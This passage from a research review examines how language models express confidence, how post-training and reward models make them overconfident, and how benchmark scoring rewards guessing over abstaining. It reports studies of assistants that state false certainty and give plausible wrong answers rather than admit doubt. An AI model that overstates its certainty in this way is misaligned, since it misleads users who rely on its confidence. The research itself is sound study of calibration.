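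The term "readout failure" may make the fault sound simpler than the results show. Miao and Ungar needed answers labeled as right or wrong to find the internal pattern associated with correctness, and ordinary pretraining text provides no such labels for the model's own answers. A probe can also show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could predict accuracy and confidence from activations at several positions where steering did not change the confidence rating.

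### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If stated confidence reflects something real inside the model, it should also predict other behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models abstain. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions and recorded four models' answers, token probabilities and stated confidence. Later they asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

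GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated token-probability confidence had been around 77%. This confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

The causal test used Gemma 3 27B, which abstained 28% of the time without steering. Steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The team attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in how much confidence the model needed before it answered. This breakdown is less informative than it looks, because the team built the steering direction from the difference between the probabilities of answering and abstaining, so steering would be expected to shift probability from one to the other.

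Their results for stated confidence are more relevant to imitation. Stated confidence correlated only modestly with token-probability confidence (about 0.3 to 0.4) and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models it improved predictions of abstention, even after the team accounted for token probabilities and difficulty. It would be unlikely to do this if it were only a stock phrase. But the team did not steer stated confidence directly, so they did not show that it causes models to abstain. Stated confidence and abstention may both depend on the same internal signal.

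### Whether models use their own markers consistently

A model could use "probably" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Readers could then learn what level the model means by it.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* tested this by measuring how often seven assistants were right when they used each marker. If answers marked "fairly certain" were right 80% of the time in one sample of questions, they should be in other samples too. Within one set of questions, a marker's past accuracy predicted its later accuracy fairly well, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08. Across different sets, the error rose to 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for percentages the assistants stated.

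The ranking of markers by accuracy also changed from one question set to the next, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Answers with a given marker were more accurate on easy sets and less accurate on hard ones. A consistent speaker would use "fairly certain" less often on hard questions, so that the answers marked this way stayed about as accurate.

But accuracy may be the wrong standard, since a model can be confident and wrong. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore compared uncertainty markers with internal confidence. They estimated that confidence from agreement between samples, then averaged it over all sentences containing a given marker.

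One study tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. Depending on the model, a marker's average was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The order of the markers seemed more stable than in the earlier study, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they excluded that marker, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed the same for one small Qwen model. So for most models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge.

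Imitation could produce this inconsistency, because people also use the same word for very different probabilities depending on the subject and the listener. The inconsistency counts against the idea that models translate an internal signal into words on one fixed scale.

### An internal signal on a borrowed scale

A model's stated confidence can reflect both imitation of human text and a readout of its internal signal. Suppose the signal accurately estimates that three answers have a 30%, 50% and 80% chance of being correct. The model has also learned from human text that people usually rate their own answers between 85 and 95, so it rates these 85, 90 and 95, following the signal's order. Its average confidence is 90% and its expected accuracy is 53%, so it is overconfident by 37 percentage points even though its ratings are in the right order.

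Something like this would explain why ratings can respond to a model's internal state and still cluster on a few high values, and why shifting the ratings can improve calibration so much. But the scale could come from several sources, including human text, the example answers used in instruction tuning and the rewards in later training.

Miao and Ungar provide some evidence that part of the mechanism behind stated confidence forms before post-training and survives it. They found the activation pattern for high confidence ratings in base models by adding notes to the prompt that called for different levels of confidence. They then used this pattern to steer the assistant versions of the same models. Llama 3.1 8B's assistant version normally gave an average rating of 88%, which fell to 11% or rose to 96% depending on the direction of steering. Post-training could still be the reason the normal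 rating is as high as 88%.

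## The same models before and after post-training

Many developers release a base model together with the assistant they built from it. Researchers can give both models the same questions and measure their confidence the same way, so any difference comes from post-training. Studies of token probabilities agree that base models are close to calibrated and that post-training makes them overconfident. Stated confidence is harder to interpret. Base models also state poorly calibrated numbers, but studies disagree about whether those numbers are too high or too low.

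### Early comparisons

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They labelled each option with a letter and measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration generally improved with size, but it also depended on the format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

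In what they called a quick experiment, they also tested assistants trained with RLHF. The assistants' probabilities were far too extreme, but a single correction largely fixed them on three different tests. The correction, called temperature scaling, raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The team used *T* = 2.5. If one option has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, this setting lowers the first to 68% and leaves the order unchanged. RLHF had apparently made the probabilities more extreme by a similar amount on all three tests without destroying the information in them.

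OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of the change. It plots how often answer options were correct against the probability GPT-4 gave them, on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The base model is close to perfectly calibrated, and the post-trained model is clearly less so. But these plots, like the comparison at Anthropic, concern token probabilities, not the confidence a model expresses in writing.

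Companies did not release token probabilities for most assistants of that time, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) estimated them in *Just Ask for Calibration* from the agreement between ten samples. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, this estimate had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the percentages ChatGPT stated. On science exam questions, the stated percentages were only slightly better than the estimate (0.23 against 0.26). Asking ChatGPT for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the ECE of its stated percentages to 0.07. Claude 1's stated percentages were worse than the estimate on these questions.

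Tian and colleagues concluded that the confidence assistants state can often be better calibrated than their own probabilities. They did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so the result doesn't show that post-training improved stated confidence. Later tests have also not always found this advantage. On harder questions, Tao and colleagues found that two newer assistants had a higher ECE for stated percentages than for agreement between samples.

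### Six pairs of models on one exam

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured both kinds of confidence before and after post-training. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on four-option questions from MMLU.

Assistants normally receive text in a chat format, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. The researchers tested each assistant twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once in the chat format, to separate the effect of the format from that of training. They measured confidence in four ways: the probabilities of the answer letters, P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE over the six pairs.

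| Reading | Base model | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

For token probabilities, the ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 in the base models and from 0.11 to 0.42 in the assistants using the chat format. About five-sixths of the average increase remained when the assistants used the plain prompt, so most of it comes from training rather than the format. The assistants were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the base models, so their confidence rose by more than their accuracy.

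For stated percentages, the ECE was already between 0.17 and 0.52 in the base models, and it rose to between 0.41 and 0.71 in the assistants. This is the most direct clue to inheritance in these comparisons, because no rater or reward had influenced the base models, yet the percentages they wrote were far from their accuracy. On average, nearly two-thirds of the assistants' error was present before post-training.

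The first and third rows of the table are not quite comparable, though. The probabilities of the four letters must add up to 100%, so they average 25%, which is also the share of options that are right. They can be too extreme, but not too high on average. The stated percentages have no such limit, because the model rates each option in a separate prompt. P(True) also rates each option separately, so it is a better comparison for the stated percentages. In the base version of Gemma 3 27B, P(True) had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.52 for the stated percentage. So this model's probabilities contained a good judgement of each answer, but its written percentages did not match it.

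### The effect of rating wrong answers

The researchers put each of the four options into the prompt in turn, as if it were the answer, and asked for the model's confidence in it. Only one option in four was correct, so a model that rated every option at 80% would have an ECE of 0.55. If the same model rated only the option it would choose, and chose correctly 70% of the time, its ECE would be 0.10. A model that always answered "50%" would have an ECE of 0.25 when rating all four options.

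Five of the six base models must have rated many answers too highly, because their ECE for stated percentages was above 0.25. Underconfidence can add at most 0.25 to the ECE, since the gap in an underconfident bin can't be larger than the accuracy in that bin, and accuracy averages 25% over all the options. But most of the answers rated too highly were wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, whereas a user wants to know how far to trust the answer that the model would give.

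A base model also has reason to give high ratings even if the people who wrote its training text were not overconfident. People usually believe the answers they write, so a high rating is likely to follow "Answer: B", even if B is wrong. The overstatement comes from the researchers inserting answers into the document that no informed writer would have given.

### Answers presented as the model's own

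In the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed assistants the same answer either in an earlier message of their own or in the user's message. The assistants rated an answer more highly when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. The researchers call this "ownership bias". It varied widely between models, and for stated percentages it was under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B but 35 points in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias, at 11 points for stated percentages.

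This suggests a simple fix. After the model answers, the developer puts the answer into a new user message and asks how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this reduced the average ECE for percentages from 0.61 to about 0.43, close to the base models' 0.39. The average for phrases fell from 0.50 to about 0.24, better than the base models'.

Any change that lowers a model's ratings will look good on a test where three-quarters of the answers are wrong. But the fix also helped on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options, where it lowered the average ECE for percentages by 0.06 to 0.15. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), so the answer's position may not explain the whole difference.

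Kadavath and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in base models, which rated their own sampled answers as more plausible than other options. But their prompts did not show who had written the answer. A model has trouble detecting its own mistakes because it mainly produces answers to which it assigns a high probability. Ownership bias, by contrast, appears even when the answers are identical, so it depends on the assistant's role in the conversation. Models learn that role largely in post-training, although people's habit of standing by their own statements may also contribute to the bias.

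### Ratings of the chosen answer only

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three pairs of models in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. For each question, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, then used a second prompt to ask the model to rate only that option, giving the probability from 0 to 1 that it was correct. The table shows averages over three sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC-Easy, MMLU and CommonsenseQA).

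| Model | Base: stated confidence | Base: accuracy | Assistant: stated confidence | Assistant: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 79% | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 66% | 93% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 72% | 91% | 76% |

The base models' stated confidence was lower than their accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence averaged 27.4%, while its accuracy was 85.2%. Post-training raised stated confidence in all nine comparisons. The Mistral and Llama assistants became overconfident, while the Qwen assistant remained underconfident.

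After post-training, the expected calibration error (ECE) for token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, from 0.05 to 0.13 on average. The ECE for stated confidence fell in six of the nine, because some base models' stated confidence had been far below their accuracy. This seems to contradict Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that stated confidence becomes less well calibrated.

Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and much of the conflict between their results can be explained by which answers the model rated. In the test by Proskurina and colleagues, the base model gave its chosen answers an average rating of 48% and got 64% of them right, so it was underconfident by 16 points. If it had also given about 48% to the options it didn't choose, it would have been overconfident by 23 points across all four options, since only 25% of them are right. A model that rates every answer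 near 50% would therefore appear underconfident in one study and overconfident in the other.

A model's stated confidence in its chosen answer is closer to what users see, and here the evidence favours post-training as the source of high ratings. The Llama 3.1 8B assistant gave an average rating of 91%, but the base model did not show these high ratings when it received the same prompt. This suggests that post-training also caused the high ratings that Miao and Ungar's Llama assistant gave without steering.

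In a much larger comparison, however, base models often expressed high confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. The models rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10. The average ECE of these ratings was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for instruction-tuned ones. Smaller base models often gave ratings of about 8 or 10. Unlike in the test by Proskurina and colleagues, the base models first saw two worked examples, each with a confidence rating.

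Zhang and colleagues also compared the ratings with the token probabilities of the chosen answers. When they averaged both for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.26 among base models and almost exactly zero among instruction-tuned ones. Question by question, however, the average correlation was 0.12 in base models and 0.17 in instruction-tuned ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The drop in the averaged data therefore doesn't establish that instruction tuning cuts the link between what a model writes and its internal probabilities.

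The link was therefore weak both before and after tuning. The averages for instruction-tuned models show no correlation partly because they bunch together. When a model's token probabilities are close to 100% and its ratings are close to 10 on nearly every task, there is little variation to correlate.

Proskurina and colleagues also looked for signs of greater certainty in the models' explanations by sampling five explanations for each answer and comparing their wording. After instruction tuning, the five were more similar in all nine comparisons, but the share of distinct word pairs rose in some and fell in others. Neither change consistently went with better or worse calibration. The greater similarity matters to anyone who measures confidence by agreement between samples, because similar samples provide less independent evidence.

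### Confidence at each stage of post-training

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant doesn't show which stage of post-training caused the difference. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Tülu 3, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage. They asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The last column of the table shows what share of all answers meeting this threshold were wrong.

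| Stage | Confident errors | As a share of all questions | Confident right answers | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 621 | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

The share of questions with a confident error grew 13.7-fold from the base model to the final one. Part of this growth is harmless, because the model also gave nearly four times as many confident right answers. The error rate in the last column is a better guide to calibration, and it roughly tripled. An error rate somewhat above 5% would not prove overconfidence, since a three-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of only 86%. But the steady rise from one stage to the next is hard to explain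 except as growing overconfidence.

Instruction tuning quadrupled the number of confident errors, preference training added the most, and reinforcement learning added another 231. The first token also became more predictable at each stage, so the model was settling on one answer earlier.

The direction of this change is much more certain than its 13.7-fold size. In the paper's main comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes 38 confident errors, not 63, which would make the increase 22-fold. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether the assistants were more or less accurate than their base models.

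Huang and colleagues also followed Zephyr, an assistant based on Mistral-7B. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is probably because the wrong answers grew from about 3 tokens to about 12. A full sentence contains ordinary words that the model could easily have replaced, which lowers the average probability. The answers became even longer after DPO, but confident errors still increased fifty-fold, so DPO's effect is clear. This agrees with what Nakkiran and colleagues found in a similar series of models.

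Preference training can have this effect even if no one preferred a confident tone. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. For DPO, the preferred response was the correct answer and the rejected one was a random wrong option or an empty response, so the data didn't reflect any human preference for confident prose. DPO still made the model's token probabilities less calibrated, as did reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers left them well calibrated.

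Differences in training data may explain why this last result differs from Tülu 3's, where confident errors increased during instruction tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* fine-tuned the model on answers to the kinds of questions it later tested, so log loss directly rewarded accurate probabilities for those answers. Tülu 3's instruction tuning used about 940,000 examples of many kinds, so it did not necessarily reward accurate probabilities for answers about obscure people and places.

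Post-training can change a model's token probabilities without changing how well its hedges match its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) scored this match for Tülu 3 and found an average of 0.40 after instruction tuning and 0.40 again after DPO, although confident errors more than doubled between the two stages. The score measures the match, not how much the model hedges, so the wording could have become more confident along with the probabilities. Still, an increase in token-probability confidence doesn't show that the model's prose has become a less reliable guide to what it knows.

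The effect of the chat format also depends on the measure. Huang and colleagues gave three assistants questions both in the chat format and as plain text. Without the chat format, about half of the increase in confident errors remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. They attribute most of the increase to training, but by their own counts the format accounts for at least half of it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much smaller effect of the format because they measured the average gap over all levels of confidence. A count of answers above 0.95 is more sensitive because a small rise in probability can push many answers past that threshold.

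### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Newer assistants often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do this in several ways. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to separate copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from correct solutions written by a stronger model (supervised fine-tuning). Another received a reward for each correct final answer (reinforcement learning). The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities at each step (on-policy distillation).

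They measured confidence by how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens. They then tested whether this confidence, measured before the model began to reason, was higher on problems it would go on to solve. The average AUROC was 0.59 for the original assistant, 0.53 after fine-tuning, 0.64 after distillation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail.

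After the reasoning was complete, the order changed. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, either from all of them or only from the most confident tenth. Keeping only the most confident solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but lowered it by about 5 points for the other two trained models.

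This happens because confidence develops differently during a solution after each kind of training. After reinforcement learning, confidence indicated little about whether an attempt was correct until the model had settled on an approach. After distillation, it was useful early on, but later in the solution wrong attempts could have higher confidence than right ones. After fine-tuning, the gap in confidence between right and wrong attempts stayed fairly steady, which made it possible to stop bad attempts early. On one set of competition problems, stopping low-confidence attempts early raised the share of correct answers from 19% to 27%.

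Reinforcement learning removed useful information from the model's confidence at one point and added it at another, which qualifies the idea that it simply ruins confidence. Li and colleagues measured discrimination, not whether confidence was too high, so their results don't contradict the growth in confident errors in Tülu 3. They also started from a finished assistant and did not ask for stated confidence, so their experiment provides limited evidence about whether models inherit overstated certainty from human text.

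### Can researchers measure a base model's stated confidence fairly?

To get a confidence rating from a base model, researchers have to write a document in which a rating would naturally come next, and how they write it can determine the result.

A prompt with no examples may not be enough for the model to identify the task. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples, but well calibrated with 20. Proskurina and colleagues got a similar result from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its stated confidence averaged 49%, 48% and 47% on three sets of questions, although its accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would also average about 50%. The model's low stated confidence may therefore mean only that the prompt didn't make clear what kind of number to write.

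Examples make the task clear, but they also give the model ratings to copy. Zhang and colleagues found that very high ratings in the examples pushed the model's ratings up. If all the examples had the same rating, the model's ratings tended to fall within a narrow range. So the ECE of 0.19 they report for base models partly reflects the examples they chose, not only what the models learned from human text.

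A deeper problem is that a base model's confidence ratings should depend on whose document it appears to be continuing. It should predict different ratings from an examiner, a nervous student and a forum user who enjoys arguments. Post-training gives an assistant a usual manner, so we can ask how confident the assistant normally is.

A fairer test would give the base model and the assistant the same examples and vary the confidence ratings in them, from too low to accurate to too high. Each model would rate only the answers it chose. If the base model's ratings exceeded its accuracy even after well-calibrated examples, that would be good evidence that it learned overconfidence in pretraining. If its ratings followed the examples, then pretraining would have taught it how to use a scale but not how high its ratings should be.

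Researchers could also have a base model continue ordinary encyclopedia entries, forum answers and news reports, without asking it for ratings, and then check whether its hedged and unhedged claims are true. This would measure the confidence the model expresses in its wording, which seems the most likely kind to be inherited from human text. Few studies have yet compared base models with assistants on this measure.

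## Human raters, reward models and test scoring as sources of overconfidence

After a model is pretrained on what people write, preference training teaches it which answers people like, and the two can differ. A careful writer hedges a doubtful claim, but a rater who can't check the claim may choose the answer without the hedge because it sounds better informed. If many raters do this, the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower, and reinforcement learning then makes the assistant hedge less. The assistant would have inherited its certainty from the raters, even if no writer in its training text had overstated anything.

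Rewards that don't depend on human preferences can also make a model overconfident. For example, a developer can give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. So if a model becomes more confident during post-training, human raters aren't necessarily the cause.

### Certainty markers in nine assistants

Kaitlyn Zhou, who led the 2023 study of certainty markers in GPT-3 prompts, later studied the markers that assistants write themselves. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to nine assistants from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. One of their 49 prompts asked only the question, and the others also asked for reasoning, for an expression of certainty or doubt, or for both.

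With the simple prompt, only 5% of answers contained a marker of any kind. Asking for reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking for markers raised it to 65%. Across the 48 prompts with extra instructions, 20% of answers contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Six of the nine assistants used significantly more boosters than hedges, while two of the smaller ones, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, did the opposite.

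Answers with boosters such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The markers were therefore somewhat informative, but almost half of the answers with boosters were wrong. These percentages describe assistants from 2023, not current ones.

To test how people respond to such markers, the team also showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities and the first words of an AI assistant's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer. They relied on 89% of the replies that expressed certainty, 86% of the plain ones and 10% of the hedged ones. An assistant that drops its hedges therefore gains almost as much trust as one that says it is certain.

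In a 50-round game, new participants saw Marvin's whole answers and found out after each choice whether it had been right. When Marvin's markers were reliable, participants chose correctly 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters among the first 20 questions. Participants averaged 76% in that phase and only 86% later, when the markers had become reliable. When Marvin instead gave five right answers with hedges, participants averaged 66% at first but 98% later. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Still, the game suggests that people learn to distrust misplaced certainty when they see its results, which a rater who only compares pairs of answers does not.

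### Hedges in base models, reward scores and preference data

Zhou and colleagues also gave their prompts to earlier versions of some of the assistants, one of the few comparisons of wording across training stages. In the GPT-3 family, the base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, while the model trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat models, but the chat model's training included both instruction tuning and RLHF.

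This is evidence against the idea that models simply inherit overconfidence from text. The base models were closest to human writing, and they tended to express doubt, as Stack Exchange answers do. However, a base model may continue the text of a prompt that asks for certainty markers instead of following the request, and the counts don't show whether either kind of model expressed certainty or doubt about the appropriate answers.

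To look for the cause, the researchers tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capitals, with 30 different ways of introducing the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would choose:

$$P(\text{rater chooses A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

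By this formula, the average scores imply that a rater would choose a plain answer over a hedged one 99.7% of the time, a plain answer over a boosted one 96% of the time, and a boosted answer over a hedged one 94% of the time. An assistant trained on this reward should therefore write mostly plain statements, and use boosters more than hedges when a prompt requires a marker. The chatbots did this, although their training had not used this reward model.

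The human judgements were much less lopsided. In four datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Zhou and colleagues compared the texts in pairs and found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They concluded that raters are biased against doubt but not in favour of boosters.

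A preference that small can't account for the reward scores. Even if raters chose the plain text 59 times out of 100, the matching difference in reward would be log(59/41), or about 0.36, but the measured difference was 5.9. The reward model seems to have greatly amplified a slight preference, at least on short questions about capitals, which may have been unlike most of its training data. One of the four datasets was also synthetic, so some of the preferences may not have come from people.

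The raters may even have had good reason to reject hedged texts. In the test of nine assistants, hedged answers were wrong more often than answers that stressed their certainty, so a rater who didn't know the subject could have used hedges to judge accuracy. Hedges stop being useful for this when training rewards the assistant for leaving them out, because it then gives the same wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

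### Assertive answers and missed errors

Counts in preference data can't show whether raters dislike hedges or bad answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to separating the two by changing the tone on purpose. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowd workers rated the texts' quality, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

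The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Different people gave the two ratings, so one person's general impression of a text can't explain this. But good texts may sound assertive because they are good, so the correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward tone. The result for missed errors is stronger evidence, because the researchers had their own error counts for comparison.

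In an earlier experiment with different texts, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of fault lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors much less. If raters treat "I don't know" as a kind of refusal, an assistant would get higher ratings for giving a false answer than for admitting ignorance.

They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than it improves answers. The models differ in many other ways, and two of the three authors worked at Cohere.

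### Reward models and confidence numbers

Reward models can also favour answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each. In one condition, the two answers were identical except for the number, which was 7 to 10 in one copy and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a better score, whether the answer was good or bad.

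Raters probably did not teach reward models directly to prefer high confidence scores, because preference datasets seldom contain such scores. The reward models may have generalized from raters' dislike of hedges. But a reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned assistant, so it could also have learned from pretraining text that good answers and high confidence scores go together. In that case, the assistant would pick up a habit from human writing through its reward, which would make it harder to separate the influence of text from the influence of raters' judgements.

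Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. Both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. In the first, PPO-M, they trained the reward model further, to score high confidence above low confidence on answers that raters had chosen and below it on answers that raters had rejected. In the second, PPO-C, they left the reward model alone and changed the calculation. They removed the confidence line, scored the bare answer and then adjusted the score:

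$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward only for answers that score above the average. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 at 90% confidence and 1.4 at 20%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%.

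Neither method requires knowing which answers are correct, because the raters' choice or the reward model's score serves as the measure of correctness. The adjustment is also linear in *s*, so stating 0% or 100% always earns the highest reward, unlike under a proper scoring rule.

The table gives the average expected calibration error over six sets of questions when the models answered without reasoning first.

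| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| PPO, ordinary reward, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the reward model. With the ordinary reward model, Llama stopped varying its stated confidence. On two of the six sets, its accuracy and calibration error add up to exactly 1 and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, so it must have stated full confidence in practically every answer. The corrected reward model prevented this without reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that a biased reward can cause stated overconfidence.

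The second row is weaker evidence against RLHF. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama it lowered the calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly because accuracy improved. The PPO training prompts didn't ask for confidence, so few responses gave confidence scores that the reward model could affect. If the instruction-tuned Llama was overconfident at every level, it already stated about 94% confidence on average, while only 51% of its answers were right. Most of that gap existed before any reward model had influenced this model. Much of it also remained after the corrections, and PPO-M raised Llama's average AUROC only from 0.51 to 0.56.

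These reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The newer assistants that reviewed papers in *Style over Substance* penalized both added hedges and added boosters. This is closer to OpenAssistant's preference for plain statements than to a general preference for certainty.

### Why test scoring favours guessing

Test scoring also encourages overconfidence. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average. Kalai and colleagues proved that, whatever the test-taker believes, the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

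Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions on a 100-question test, and each would get 20% of the other 40 right by guessing. If one model abstains on those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores 68. The second ranks higher on accuracy even though it makes 32 false statements.

A penalty for errors changes this. If an error costs *L* points and the answer has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

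$$p - L(1-p), \qquad \text{which is positive only if } p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and a blank scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

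Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine of them, including the science exam GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, but a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a plausible false answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

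The final version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows in practice how abstaining when unsure can lower a model's accuracy score. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading reasoning models of late 2025. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and the score that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer.

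| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for every model. A developer who cares about an accuracy leaderboard therefore has a reason to leave it out.

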